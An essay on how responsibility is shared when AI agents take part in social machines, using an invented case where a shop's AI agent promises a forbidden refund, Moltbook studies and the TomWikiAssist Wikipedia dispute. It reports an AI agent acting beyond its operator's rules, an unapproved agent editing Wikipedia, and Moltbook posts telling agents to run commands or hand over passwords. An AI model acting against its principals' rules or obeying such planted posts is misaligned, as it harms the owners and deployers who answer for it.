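# AI systems as participants in social machines, and who is responsible for what they do

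## Social machines, their participants, and what responsibility means

A social machine is a system of people and technical parts that interact in a structured way to perform a task no single part could perform. Examples include online encyclopedias, auctions, post offices, car factories, and a shop that leaves some of its customer service to an AI system. Each person does a small piece of the work and software does more of it, so the result has no single author, and when it harms somebody it can be hard to say who should answer for it.

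The term "social machine" took on its present meaning in *Weaving the Web* (1999), by Mark Fischetti and Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web. They imagined processes in which "people do the creative work and the machine does the administration". In *The Theory and Practice of Social Machines*, Shadbolt, O'Hara and colleagues (2019) keep the idea but drop the division of labour, because in practice either side may do either kind of work. They add that a social machine does not need a computer. The *Oxford English Dictionary*, for instance, grew out of examples of word usage that volunteers sent in response to appeals from 1857 onwards.

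In *On Social Machines for Algorithmic Regulation*, Cristianini and Scantamburlo (2019) start from the ordinary notion of a machine as several parts, each with a definite function, that interact in a specific way to perform a particular task. The parts can be hydraulic, electric or mechanical. When people perform some of the subtasks, it is a social machine. Cristianini and Scantamburlo require only that a single part could hardly perform the task alone, which is slightly looser than requiring that no single part could.

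The moving assembly line is one of their examples. A product travels along a row of workstations, and at each one a person or machine repeats the same operation. It does not matter who or what performs the operation, as long as it is done in the same way and takes the same time. The workers do not control the whole process, and they can do their jobs without knowing what their actions produce together.

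Wikipedia's editors, by contrast, decide for themselves what to write, within strict rules on matters such as neutral wording, verifiable content and settling disputes. They also debate and revise those rules themselves. Software stores the current text of each article and shows it to everyone, so each editor starts where the last one left off. Shadbolt and colleagues place Wikipedia among the social machines that require people to engage with one another, through conversations, arguments and sometimes "edit wars".

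### Participants, interfaces and levels

A participant is a member of a social machine who carries out some of its subtasks. The word normally refers to people, but definitions differ on whether machines count. Smart and Shadbolt, in *Social Machines* (2014), use the phrase "participant machinery" for both people and technology. Participation does not require consent, or even awareness. YouTube viewers, for example, give the site information about videos just by watching them. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks, know which task they are doing, but Cristianini and Scantamburlo point out that they may not know its purpose or what else is part of the machine.

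An interface is the structured channel through which a participant receives tasks and returns results. It can be a paper form, a phone app or a programming interface, which lets one program send requests to another. Whoever designs the interface decides what a participant sees and which actions are available. Because all tasks and results pass through the interface, one participant can replace another without changing the rest of the system. For example, a shop can put an AI system behind a chat window where an employee used to answer. A participant who does harm may also have been unable to foresee it, because the interface never showed the relevant fact.

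The participant level is the behaviour of individual members, and the system level is the behaviour of the whole; much of the literature calls these "micro" and "macro". The two can differ a great deal. In the ESP game, an online game, the software pairs strangers at random, shows both the same picture and rewards them for guessing the word the other will type. They cannot communicate, so the best strategy is to type the most fitting label. People are playing a game at the participant level, while the system as a whole produces labelled images. According to figures Cristianini and Scantamburlo cite, 5,000 players could label more than 400 million images in a month.

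Members of a system sometimes do damage by pursuing goals that differ from its stated aim. University rankings began as a way to make universities more answerable to the public, but some universities responded by hiring "ranking managers" and manipulating internal rules to raise their scores. A finding about a system therefore proves little about its members, and vice versa, because a system can cause harm even when every member does the job properly, and can work well even when a member behaves badly.

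### AI agents and the parties around them

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools, accounts or other systems. Researchers have not settled on a definition. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 widely used products, decline to choose among the existing ones and apply four working tests instead:

- Autonomy: the product can do most of a task by itself, though it may still need its user for critical decisions.
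- Goal complexity: it can take a high-level goal without step-by-step instructions and reliably make at least three tool calls on its own.
- Environmental interaction: it can change things as well as converse, which in practice means that it has write access to a computer and can choose its tools.
- Generality: it can cope with under-specified instructions and adapt to new, related tasks.

An earlier edition, *The AI Agent Index* (2025), used three looser criteria, one of which was that the system's actions affect the world with little or no human mediation. This criterion is probably the most important for questions of responsibility. A chatbot often causes harm only when a person acts on what it wrote, and that person had a chance to stop. An agent that can send the message or issue the payment itself removes that chance, unless someone deliberately adds a step where a person can intervene.

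A product description that reads "autonomous agent" is no evidence about who deserves blame, because both words can be used in technical senses that don't imply moral responsibility. Staufer and colleagues use "autonomy" only for automation without a human in the loop, and they treat words such as "choose" and "pursue" as shorthand for computational processes. Moral philosophers use "autonomy" in a more demanding sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), an autonomous person acts on authentic thoughts and motivations of her own and can control her behaviour. In software engineering, according to *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calling something an "agent" raises no question of rights or responsibilities.

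An AI system's developer builds it, and its deployer puts it into service. The operator sets up and runs a particular instance, for example by writing its instructions and connecting it to a database. The user makes requests of it or deals with it in some other way. A company can hold more than one of these roles or share a role with other companies. Nearly all of the 30 products in the 2025 index ran on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, so the firm that sells an agent often did not train the underlying model.

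The terms for the people involved vary, which matters when comparing contracts with research. One scale that Staufer and colleagues draw on reserves "operator" for a user who works the system closely, at the opposite end from a user who only observes. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of how AI agents behave, discusses the owner, the user who triggered an action and the organisation that deployed the agent, but leaves open which of them should be responsible. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes an older habit, in which people typically hold a machine's operator responsible and sometimes turn to the manufacturer when the machine departs from its specification. This works best when the specification defines exactly what the machine should do, which an open-ended goal does not.

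### An invented case: the forbidden refund

A shop sells coffee machines online. Its rules forbid refunds on machines that a customer has used. The shop uses an AI agent to answer customers' messages. A software firm built the agent, and the shop's customer service manager set it up, wrote its instructions and reads its logs.

On Monday the manager sees in the logs that the agent has promised somebody a refund on a used machine. The software has a setting that holds every refund promise until an employee approves it. Switching it on would take her a minute, but she is busy and puts it off until the following week. On Wednesday another customer asks about a machine he has used for a month, and the agent promises him a full refund. He relies on that promise and orders a new machine elsewhere. The shop then refuses the refund.

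The software firm is the developer here, the shop is the deployer, the manager is the operator and the customer is the user. More than one of them can be correctly called "responsible", because the word has several meanings. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart showed this with a story that Deborah G. Johnson retells in *Responsibility*. A sea captain was responsible for the safety of his passengers. He got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of his ship. Doctors considered him responsible for his actions, a court found him criminally responsible, and he always maintained that the winter storms were responsible. Hart drew four senses of the word from the story: role, cause, liability and mental capacity. Accountability, which political scientists have studied separately, is a useful addition.

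### What each kind of responsibility requires

Anything that contributes to an outcome is causally responsible for it, whether or not it is to blame. Storms and software can both be causally responsible. *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009), a paper on criminal law, gives the example of a visitor who knocks over a vase because a child has run into him. His stumble helped to break the vase, but he did nothing wrong. In the refund case, the agent generated the promise, the software firm built the agent, the shop deployed it, the manager left the setting off, and the customer's question played a part. Listing these causes shows where to look for blame, but does little to settle who deserves it.

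Role responsibility consists of the duties that come with a position, such as doctor, parent or captain. It exists before anything has gone wrong, and an organisation can create it by giving somebody a job. The manager has it for the agent's messages, because supervising them is part of her work. The shop, as a seller, ought to tell customers its real terms. The software firm owes the shop a product that does what the firm said it would. The customer has no comparable duty to check what the shop's service desk tells him against the shop's rules.

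A person is morally responsible when it is fitting to praise or blame her. Philosophers usually set two conditions, control and knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides them slightly differently, into three requirements that most accounts share: the person must be causally connected to the outcome, able to know and consider the possible consequences, and free to choose how to act. The visitor whom the child pushed lacked control. If the owner had just moved the vase behind a door, a visitor who broke it by opening the door would have lacked knowledge, and would also be blameless.

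A person's responsibility depends on what she should have known as well as what she did know, though how far this goes is disputed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* asks whether a blameworthy person must be aware that her conduct is wrong all things considered, or whether it could be enough that she believed it had the features that made it wrong, or was merely capable of noticing them. It treats this as a separate question from control. A person can fully control a system without knowing what it is about to do, or foresee harm without being able to stop it.

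The refund case does not depend on the outcome of that dispute. Johnson counts people as blameworthy when they can understand and control their behaviour, they did something they were not supposed to do (failing in a role is enough), and their act or omission caused the harm. The manager meets all three conditions. She knew from Monday's log what the agent might do, she could have prevented it in a minute, and it was her job to do so. She is at least partly morally responsible for the broken promise. The customer is not, since he asked an honest question and had no reason to doubt the reply. Nothing in the story counts against the software firm either, though that would change if it had known of the fault and kept quiet.

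Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the person or body to whom the actor answers. The actor must explain and justify his conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The consequences can be informal, such as bad publicity, and need not follow in every case, but they must be possible. Bovens argues that without that possibility, the actor is only providing information. By that standard, a company that publishes its agent's logs is transparent, but it is accountable only if a specific person or body can question it about the logs and it may face consequences for its answers.

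In *Accountability in artificial intelligence*, Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi (2023) apply this definition to AI and connect it with delegation, in which one party entrusts a task to another, who must then answer for how it went. They expect designers, developers and deployers to answer for AI systems. They also observe that accountability and moral responsibility can occur separately, since a person may have to answer for something that was not her fault, or be at fault without having anyone in particular to answer to.

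In the shop, the manager is accountable to the director, who gave her the job and can question and discipline her. The software firm is accountable to the shop if their contract lets the shop demand explanations and, say, withhold payment. The shop may be accountable to a consumer authority, if one has the power to investigate it.

Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or to suffer a penalty, and it can exist without moral fault. Johnson gives the example of a company that is liable for harm from a defective product even though it did everything possible to make the product safe. Lawyers call this strict liability. It is controversial in criminal law, where a conviction also condemns the offender, and *Legal and Moral Responsibility* describes a compromise that legislators increasingly use. Under Britain's Food Safety Act 1990, a prosecutor need only prove that a shopkeeper sold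 food that failed the safety requirements. Conviction still depends on fault, but the shopkeeper has to disprove it by showing that she took all reasonable precautions.

Suppose the law where the coffee shop operates binds a seller to whatever its service channel promises. The shop is then liable and owes the customer his refund. The manager owes him nothing, although she is the one who deserves the blame. The shop would have to pay even if she had done her job perfectly.

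Suppose Monday's log had contained no false promise, and the manager had tested the agent on refund questions and got correct replies every time. The agent would still have caused the promise, supervising it would still be her job, the director could still ask her what happened, and the shop would still owe the money. But she would not be morally responsible, because she neither knew of the danger nor had reason to. If nobody else met the conditions for moral responsibility, there would be what philosophers call a responsibility gap.

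### The order of decisions

Anyone who has to settle such a case, or write rules before one arises, needs to make the decisions in a sensible order. For instance, if an AI system only carries out what someone else chose, the search for responsible people can start with that person. Legal liability comes last because the law may place it on a party not identified in any of the earlier steps, as it did with the shop. Mistakes are possible at every step, since people do not always assign blame accurately when an AI system is involved.

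1. Does the AI system carry out actions that someone else chose, or does it choose its own?
2. Is it a participant in the social machine or part of the machinery?
3. Could the system itself bear responsibility?
4. Which people are responsible, including where no one controlled the outcome?
5. Does the act belong to the group and to no single member?
6. How can people stay in control while the system acts?
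7. Which contributors does the action trace back to, and how should they share responsibility for it?
8. Who is legally liable?

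## Telling directed participants from autonomous ones

A participant is directed if someone or something else chooses its actions, and autonomous if it chooses them itself. *Social Machinery and Intelligence*, by Cristianini, Ladyman and Scantamburlo, draws this distinction but calls directed participants "heteronomous". The distinction helps to identify the person, if any, who chose a harmful action, but it does not show who deserves blame.

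Their definition is deliberately broad. An agent is anything that can change its surroundings and has more than one possible action. It is autonomous if its own internal processes choose the action based on its past and present interactions with those surroundings. An assembly line worker following precise instructions is directed, whereas cells, plants, satnavs and automatic doors are all autonomous. An agent can be autonomous even if somebody else set its goal. Eels all tend to migrate to the Sargasso Sea, but each eel chooses its own actions along the way to suit its situation.

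### Four tests

Whether a system is directed or autonomous depends on the level being described. An excavator is directed because it needs a driver, but the excavator and driver together are autonomous. Similarly, a social machine such as a company can respond flexibly to its market while its call-centre staff read from a script, so we need to specify whether "autonomous" describes the members or the whole.

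One test is whether a participant has a complete script, which leaves it no choice among actions, or only a goal, which requires it to work out what to do. Most instructions fall somewhere between, so the test is best applied to each act and not to the job as a whole. A delivery driver, for example, receives an address but picks the route. The driver was following directions if the parcel goes to the wrong house because the address was wrong, but chose the road if the van gets stuck under a low bridge.

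**On instruction or for its own ends?** Workers on Mechanical Turk label a picture because somebody asks and pays them to, while YouTube viewers click on a video because they want to watch it. This test can give a different result from the previous one, since an employee told only to cut costs has plenty of latitude but is still pursuing the employer's end. Cristianini and colleagues note that a designer cannot expect autonomous participants to follow instructions automatically.

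Under central control, one person or program divides up the work, hands out the pieces and combines the results. Under distributed control, participants respond to each other or to traces that others have left, as ants do. YouTube viewers leave such traces, because each click affects what the site recommends to later viewers.

Directed participants are often centrally controlled, but central control is not a reliable way to identify them. In 1987 Craig Reynolds simulated a flock of birds in which each bird followed three fixed rules: avoid collisions, match the neighbours' velocity and stay near the centre. The birds made no choices, and nothing coordinated the flock. Such a system may move towards a goal that none of its members chose.

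### Top-down instructions and bottom-up incentives

Cristianini and Scantamburlo trace the difference between directed and autonomous participants to two ways of designing a social machine.

A top-down designer writes instructions for the whole task. Software called a "social compiler" may then break the task into small operations and assign each one to a person or a machine. Participants carry out their operations and receive a reward.

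A bottom-up designer instead chooses rules and rewards that lead people pursuing their own goals to produce the desired result. Mechanism design, a branch of game theory, is the study of how to do this by working backwards from the outcome to the rules. In an eBay auction, for example, every bidder wants to pay as little as possible and keep their top price private, yet the item still goes to the person willing to pay the most.

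In the ESP game, two strangers score points by typing the same word for a picture, and the rules strongly shape which words they type. Von Ahn and Dabbish explain in *Labeling Images with a Computer Game* (2004) that once a pair agrees on a word, the game forbids that word for the same picture in future, so later pairs have to find different and usually more specific ones.

The designers also had to stop large groups of players from agreeing to type "a" every time, which would win them points but produce worthless labels. Random pairing makes this difficult. If it happened anyway, the game could pair players with recorded guesses from an earlier session. The recording takes the place of a player but makes no choices, so the same game can pair a directed participant with an autonomous one.

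Wikipedia falls between the two designs because its editors revise the rules they work under. Cristianini and Scantamburlo call it "a kind of hybrid case". They consider a social machine autonomous as a whole only if its participants cannot determine its behaviour, and Wikipedia's editors can partly determine it.

### Mechanical Turk, the ESP game and YouTube

Cristianini and colleagues classify three online systems at both levels:

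| Social machine | Participant level | System level |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk | Directed: workers follow detailed instructions for each task | Directed: the person who posts the task decides what the system does |
| ESP game | Autonomous: players choose their guesses to score points | Could easily become autonomous, if the software chose players and pictures so as to label as many as possible |
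| YouTube (viewers only) | Autonomous: viewers look for entertainment or information | Autonomous: the recommender system picks videos to increase clicks and viewing time |

Two of these entries need qualification. Mechanical Turk's workers decide which tasks to accept, so they are directed only after they accept one. The ESP game's server added forbidden words in response to what players typed, so by a standard low enough to include automatic doors, the system was arguably autonomous from the start.

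The ESP game's figure of more than 400 million images a month is a projection, although Cristianini and colleagues write that experiments "showed" it, and Cristianini and Scantamburlo also present it as a finding. Between 9 August and 10 December 2003, 13,630 people played the game and produced 1,271,451 labels for 293,760 images. Each pair of players produced an average of 3.89 labels a minute. Von Ahn and Dabbish calculated that at this rate, 5,000 people playing 24 hours a day would need 31 days to give one label to each of the 425 million images that Google then indexed. The projection covers more than 1,400 times as many images as players had labelled, in a quarter of the time.

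The evidence for the quality of the labels is more direct, although the sample was small. Fifteen people who had not played the game looked at 20 images, each with six of its labels. On average, they said they would use about five of the six words to describe the image to someone who couldn't see it, and they found almost no labels unrelated to the image. This supports the main claim about bottom-up design, that people playing for points can do useful work nobody asked them to do.

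### AI agents can be either

The same model can run a directed agent or an autonomous one. Suppose the coffee-machine shop uses one model all year. In spring the manager reads every complaint, decides whether to give a refund and tells the agent what to write to the customer. In summer she gives the agent access to the payment system and tells it to keep customers satisfied. For refunds, the agent is directed in spring and autonomous in summer. Even in spring it chooses some of the wording, which could matter if the complaint were about rudeness.

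It therefore makes sense to begin with the instructions people have written for the agent. Much of the evidence on these comes from Moltbook, a Reddit-like social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Many of its agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that keeps an agent's settings in ordinary text files. *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026) explains the main ones: SOUL.md describes the agent's character, HEARTBEAT.md wakes it on a schedule, and MEMORY.md holds a compressed history of what it has done.

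In *When Agents Talk*, a study of security risks on Moltbook, 10a Labs (2026) stresses that people write the files that determine what an agent "believes", how it communicates and which topics it takes up. It calls the result "delegated agency" and places the agents "closer to directed personas than independent actors". But it expects some operators to write files that direct their agents precisely and others to leave them significant latitude. It did not count how many did each.

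An agent can take instructions from the site it uses as well as from its operator. Moltbook's setup file tells agents to fetch a checklist from the site every 30 minutes and carry it out. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) compares archived versions of the site's instructions with 40 days of activity, covering 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments. Agents mostly ignored general advice, such as to upvote good posts. Around 1 March, the site rewrote the checklist to include upvoting and to tell agents not to post just because some time had passed. After that, posts fell from 33,868 to 17,616 a day, and the share of comments with upvotes rose slightly, from 4.4% to 4.8%.

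This comparison has no control group, the site made several changes at once, and the data cover only four days after them. Still, the drop in posts suggests that many agents were following a script their operators had not written and may never have read.

Strangers can also try to instruct agents. 10a Labs classified 3,378 of 228,684 Moltbook posts as malicious, including some with instructions for agents to run commands on their owners' computers or hand over passwords. An agent that complied would be acting on a stranger's instructions, whatever its operator had intended. 10a Labs did not measure how often agents obeyed such posts.

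An agent's own account of its choices is weak evidence of whether it was directed. Lewis quotes an agent called Tom, which lost its access to Wikipedia after editors asked whether a human was behind it. Tom wrote on its blog that it had chosen its articles itself ("I chose them"). That may be true in the undemanding sense, but an agent whose operator had supplied a list of topics could write the same sentence. The operator's files and messages would be better evidence.

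### An attempt to measure human influence on Moltbook

Outsiders usually cannot see those files. In Moltbook's first days, agents posted about being conscious, founded a religion called Crustafarianism and published manifestos against humanity, and many observers took this for spontaneous machine behaviour. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to use the timing of posts to work out how much of this behaviour people had prompted.

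There were good reasons for suspicion. Researchers at the security firm Wiz had found that anyone could access the site's database, which showed that about 17,000 human accounts operated the 1.5 million agents the site claimed. The news site 404 Media reported that the same weakness let people post directly as any agent.

Li's method relies on OpenClaw agents waking up on a schedule, initially every four hours or more for Moltbook. An agent left to itself should post at fairly regular intervals, while prompts from a person at odd moments should disrupt that pattern. For each account, Li calculated the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the intervals between posts divided by their average length. It is 0 for an account that posts exactly every four hours and above 1 for an account with intervals of one, one and ten hours.

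The data covered 14 days and 55,932 accounts, of which 9,838 had posted at least five times, the minimum for a score. Li counted scores below 0.5 as autonomous and scores above 1 as human-influenced:

| Score | Li's reading | Accounts | Share of those scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 1,510 | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1 | Unclear | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| Above 1 | Human-influenced | 5,387 | 54.8% |

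Li also looked for the first account to post on each of six viral themes. None of these accounts posted on a clearly regular schedule, and those that started the themes of consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency posted irregularly. The first anti-human post came from an account in the unclear range, but Li attributes that theme to people as well, because its share of posts fell to about a seventh after the site came back from an outage. A fifth theme, agents' talk of "my human", echoed the site's own suggestions, and the evidence on the sixth, secret languages, was mixed.

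Li also used the outage as the main check on the method. Moltbook went offline on 31 January because of the security problem, and when it returned on 3 February every agent needed new login credentials. Li expected accounts with an attentive human operator to come back first. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the return, 87.7% were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall.

Inconsistencies in Li's account weaken this check. Li does not explain why the 36.9% differs from the 54.8% reported for the whole period. Li says in one place that human-influenced accounts returned first, and in another that agents on a regular schedule resumed before human operators did. Li also says the outage lasted 44 hours, but the start and end times given are about 68 hours apart.

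More seriously, the outage may have distorted the scores. Li does not mention removing the gap when describing the calculation. If it stayed in, an agent that posted exactly every four hours whenever the site was up would score about 1.5 over the two weeks and count as human-influenced. Accounts that posted before the outage and again soon after it would tend to look irregular whoever ran them, which could produce much of the result that Li treats as confirmation. When Li scored accounts over shorter periods after the restart, 47.9% and then 39.3% were classed as autonomous. That fits this explanation, though Li attributes part of the difference to irregularity that only shows up over longer periods.

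An agent's timing can be irregular for reasons other than human prompting. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the site changed its suggested schedule from every four hours to every 30 minutes on 5 February, in the middle of Li's study. They also found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 most active accounts that were still posting near the end of their own study. Yet these accounts typically acted at intervals of less than four minutes, and often less than one, which suggests that software was controlling them. Their measure included comments and used a lower threshold than Li's, so it does not test Li's measure directly, but it shows that irregular activity need not mean a person is at the keyboard.

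Li acknowledges that the method could not be tested on accounts known to be autonomous or human-prompted, that 82% of accounts had posted too little to classify, and that an operator could imitate a regular schedule. Scores for promotional or artificial-sounding content showed no significant association with timing. Li concludes that content and timing capture different aspects of human influence, but the result would look the same if timing did not capture human influence at all.

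The percentages therefore do not reliably estimate how many accounts people were steering. The security failures show that people could steer them and had ample opportunity to do so. Later research has not settled the numbers. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026), for instance, did not independently check that all the accounts it studied were non-human. Lewis presents three agents whose "machine signatures" are said to rule out a human puppeteer, but even clear evidence that software sent a post does not show who decided what it would say.

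Li also uses "autonomous" differently from *Social Machinery and Intelligence*, to describe accounts that apparently post without a person prompting them at the time. A program that publishes the same advertisement every four hours would get a perfect score, even though its author chose everything it does. An agent that decided for itself when it had something worth posting would look less regular and might count as human-influenced. Anyone who uses timing to investigate an incident would need to establish separately who chose the content.

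### Thermostats, Kant and blame

Cristianini and colleagues use a definition of autonomy that covers even a thermostat, because it has two possible actions and picks between them according to the temperature. They accept this, since they want a single vocabulary for organisms, machines and organisations. But nobody would blame a thermostat for overheating a greenhouse. People would ask who set it, who installed it and whether it was faulty.

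Immanuel Kant used the same pair of terms in a much more demanding sense. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), a will is autonomous when it gives itself its law. A rational being does this by acting on a principle it could will everyone to follow, and by accepting that principle because reason requires it. The will is heteronomous when it takes its principle from anything else, including the person's own desires.

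The two distinctions are independent. Someone who plays the ESP game purely for points is autonomous in the thin sense, but Kant would call their action heteronomous because it is driven by desire. A Mechanical Turk worker who follows detailed instructions is directed, but she can still judge whether they are right. If she is told to write fake reviews of a medicine, she can refuse, and if she accepts, she may share the blame. Being directed therefore does not in itself excuse a participant, at least when the participant is a person.

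Some AI agents literally give themselves rules. Lewis describes agents that draw conclusions about their own situation and write them into the files they will load next time. This falls well short of giving themselves a law in Kant's sense, which would require them to be able to judge whether they ought to follow the rule. An edited file is no evidence of that ability, because an attacker's message can steer an agent into making the same kind of edit, and the file will shape the agent's later behaviour either way.

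The thin sense still helps us work out what to ask the people involved. If the shop's manager had told the agent to promise the customer a refund, she would have chosen the promise, and we could fairly ask her why. If she told it only to keep customers satisfied, she chose the goal and the agent's powers but not the promise, so we would ask what she could have foreseen and prevented. She had seen an earlier false promise in Monday's log, so the agent's autonomy gives her no defence.

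## Deciding whether an AI system is a participant or part of the machinery

Members of a social machine usually have to follow its rules, and they may be entitled to a warning before anyone removes them. A piece of machinery, such as a printer, has no such duties or entitlements. An AI agent that writes encyclopedia articles or answers customers could be either a member or part of the machinery, and which one it is affects whether other people should deal with it as a colleague or take their complaints to whoever runs it.

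### Three definitions

In 1999, Berners-Lee and Fischetti described social machines as ones in which people do the creative work and the machine does the administration. This description makes software part of the machinery. *A Taxonomic Framework for Social Machines*, by Smart, Simperl and Shadbolt, gives counterexamples for both people and software. Some of Wikipedia's bots (programs that edit automatically) use machine learning to find and undo vandalism, a job that until recently took human insight. People who tag photos on Flickr are doing something close to administration.

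PicBreeder is a harder case for the older view. On this website, a program generates images by a process modelled on evolution, people select the ones they like, and other users take those as the starting point for new ones. Its community divides a task between people and software, but the 1999 description would make it a poor example of a social machine because the software makes every picture. Selecting could count as the creative part, as it does when a photographer picks one shot out of a hundred, but then it is no longer obvious which work is creative. This is Smart and colleagues' other complaint.

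Smart and Shadbolt define a social machine as a system in which people and technology are both "participant machinery". The phrase comes from a theory in the philosophy of mind that says a notebook or a computer can sometimes be part of the machinery of a person's thinking. A component participates if an explanation of how the whole process works has to mention it. This standard is easy to meet. Smart and colleagues suggest that even a clock can be the technological part of a social machine, because it lets people coordinate what they do. If a town's clock runs slow, everybody may be late, but people will repair the clock rather than blame it. We therefore cannot decide whether an AI agent has a member's standing by asking whether it is "participant machinery".

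Cristianini and colleagues use "participant" more narrowly, to mean only the human components of a social machine. They class robots and software as "technical artefacts", however much of the work these do.

### A person or a robot behind the same interface

But Cristianini and colleagues also observe that the rest of Uber's system can work without information about whether a person or a robot is driving a car, as long as the car follows the system's instructions. This fits poorly with their definition, under which replacing one driver with a robot would remove a participant from the social machine, even though no data passing through the app would show the change.

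There is no outright contradiction here. A cash machine cannot identify who is typing the PIN, but the account still has one owner. The narrow definition also has a purpose, since the paper is partly about the risks to people who work as components of a machine they cannot control, and a robot driver cannot be underpaid. The definition works well for identifying whom the system might wrong.

It works less well as a description of how the system runs. The "social compiler" that Cristianini and colleagues discuss assigns each subtask to whichever person or machine suits it best, and it can learn from experience how to choose. In the ESP game, a recording can take a player's place. "Participant" is the obvious word for whatever fills that place, provided it means only something that carries out a subtask.

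Interchangeability also has limits. Uber's app specifies a journey, a price and a rating, but a human driver may also notice that a passenger is ill, refuse an illegal request or give evidence after a crash. A robot that meets the app's specification replaces the driver, but perhaps only for the parts of the job that the specification covers. To judge whether an AI system does the same job as a person, we therefore need to list what the person did besides producing the output.

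### What it takes to hold a role

An AI system might count as a participant because it does a person's job, because others interact with it as an actor, or because the collective's rules give it a role with duties. The coffee-machine shop's agent meets the first two criteria but not the third. It answers the messages an employee used to answer, and customers ask it questions, argue with it and rely on what it tells them. But nobody appointed it, it owes the director no explanation, and the manager has the duty to supervise it.

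The best-known case for treating machines as actors comes from actor-network theory, an approach in sociology. Bruno Latour, one of its founders, counted as an actor anything that makes a difference to what happens. A speed bump, for example, does part of a police officer's work by making drivers slow down. Someone who studied only the people would miss why the traffic was slow.

Researchers who study human-machine networks similarly treat people and software as members of one network. In *Even Good Bots Fight* (2017), Milena Tsvetkova and colleagues found that Wikipedia bots had undone one another's edits over long periods, though nobody had designed them to do so. R. Stuart Geiger and Aaron Halfaker later examined the content of those edits and concluded that most were routine upkeep, such as correcting links after someone had moved a page, so the pattern of reversals was poor evidence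 of conflict.

In *Computer Systems* (2006), Deborah Johnson argues the opposite, that computers are components of human action. In her view, a program has no intentions of its own, and what it does depends on the intentions of its designers and users. But she does not think this makes computers morally neutral, because their design shapes what people do with them. She worries that describing a program as a separate actor makes it easier to overlook the people behind it.

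Much of this disagreement is about what "actor" means. For Latour, an actor only needs to have influence, and Johnson could accept that a speed bump has influence while still holding the council responsible for it. AI agents are a harder case for her view, because an operator who sets only a broad goal may have had no intention about a particular act. That weakens the link between the act and the operator's intentions, but it does not give the agent intentions, and whether an agent could ever deserve blame is a separate question.

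Unlike the other criteria, recognition by the rules is a status that people confer, like being treasurer of a club, so inspecting the software cannot reveal it. It normally brings duties and also entitlements, such as the right to hear the reasons for a ban and to appeal.

### Software that gives people their tasks

Software can also be on the manager's side of the interface. Cristianini and colleagues describe programming interfaces that let a developer's code order a taxi, have a pizza delivered or get images labelled. At Uber, software specifies the drivers' tasks, monitors their performance and handles their pay. Drivers can accept or decline a request, but they deal with a program where taxi drivers used to deal with a dispatcher.

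By the 1999 description, all this is administration and so belongs to the machine. That understates the importance of administration, since whoever allocates work has power over the people who need it. The software does a manager's job, and drivers respond to it much as they would to a manager. But it cannot owe them wages. The company does, and it also chose the rules the software uses to allocate journeys. A driver who objects to a decision needs to reach somebody who can override or change the program. Cristianini and colleagues mention that authorities have difficulty protecting workers managed by software. Treating the program as the boss would probably make this harder.

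### Wikipedia's rules for bots

Wikipedia has had bots since 2002, and Cristianini and colleagues estimate that more than 2,000 work on the English edition. They correct spelling, add data and fix formatting. A bot needs approval before it starts. A 2024 version of Wikipedia's bot policy also requires it to have its own account, usually with a name ending in "Bot", so that everyone can see that its edits are automated. The bot's user page must prominently identify the operator's account. The operator remains responsible for the bot's edits and for repairing its mistakes.

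Giving a bot a separate account is a sensible answer to the problem of interchangeability, because it shows that a bot made the edit, which the editing interface would otherwise hide. An approved bot has a name, a public record and a permitted task, which looks a lot like a position. But all the duties belong to the operator, so the bot is more like a licensed vehicle than a licensed driver.

An account called TomWikiAssist tested these rules in March 2026. It belonged to Tom, the agent that later insisted on its blog that it had chosen its own articles. Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia's AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026), relaying reporting by 404 Media, gives that claim some support by reporting that Tom's operator had told it to contribute to articles it found interesting.

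The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* describes the dispute in detail. Volunteers who check new articles recognised the writing as AI-generated and flagged it on 6 March. The account then admitted to being an AI agent and added to its user page, "I take responsibility for verifying the accuracy and sourcing". This promise has no effect under the bot policy, because an agent cannot take over a duty that the policy gives to its operator.

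An editor blocked the account. Blocked accounts can usually still write on their own talk page, and the agent used its page to make a formal complaint that an editor had called it a "clanker" and had posted a string of characters designed to make systems built on Anthropic's Claude models stop working. The block prevented it from posting on the noticeboard for such complaints, so it asked any uninvolved editor to consider filing one on its behalf. It then lost access to its talk page too.

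Tom was a participant by the first two criteria, because it wrote articles at a human pace and argued its case under Wikipedia's procedures. But it was an unapproved bot under the rules, and according to Tom's blog, which Gizmodo quotes, the block was fair for that reason. The blog also describes Tom as having edited for weeks, whereas The Wikipedian dates Tom's first edits to the week volunteers flagged it.

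Some Wikipedia editors thought the rule against "bot-like editing" already covered AI agents. Others pointed out that editors had mainly worried about speed and volume, and an agent can edit as slowly as a person. One editor saw no meaningful difference between how to handle an agent and how to handle a human pretending to be one. That is right when deciding whether to block the account, since either would be breaking the rules. It is less helpful after the block, because editors can question the human impostor directly but still have to find an agent's operator. Tom gave a name for its operator, but an agent can get such a name wrong, and Wikipedia has strict rules against revealing who its users are.

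In the same month the editors adopted a broader guideline against using language models to write or rewrite articles. According to Reporters' Lab's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, people may still ask a model to suggest refinements to their own writing, if they review the suggestions and the model adds no content of its own. This is close to the division of labour that Berners-Lee and Fischetti imagined. That division does not accurately describe what machines do in social machines, but a collective can still adopt it as a rule.

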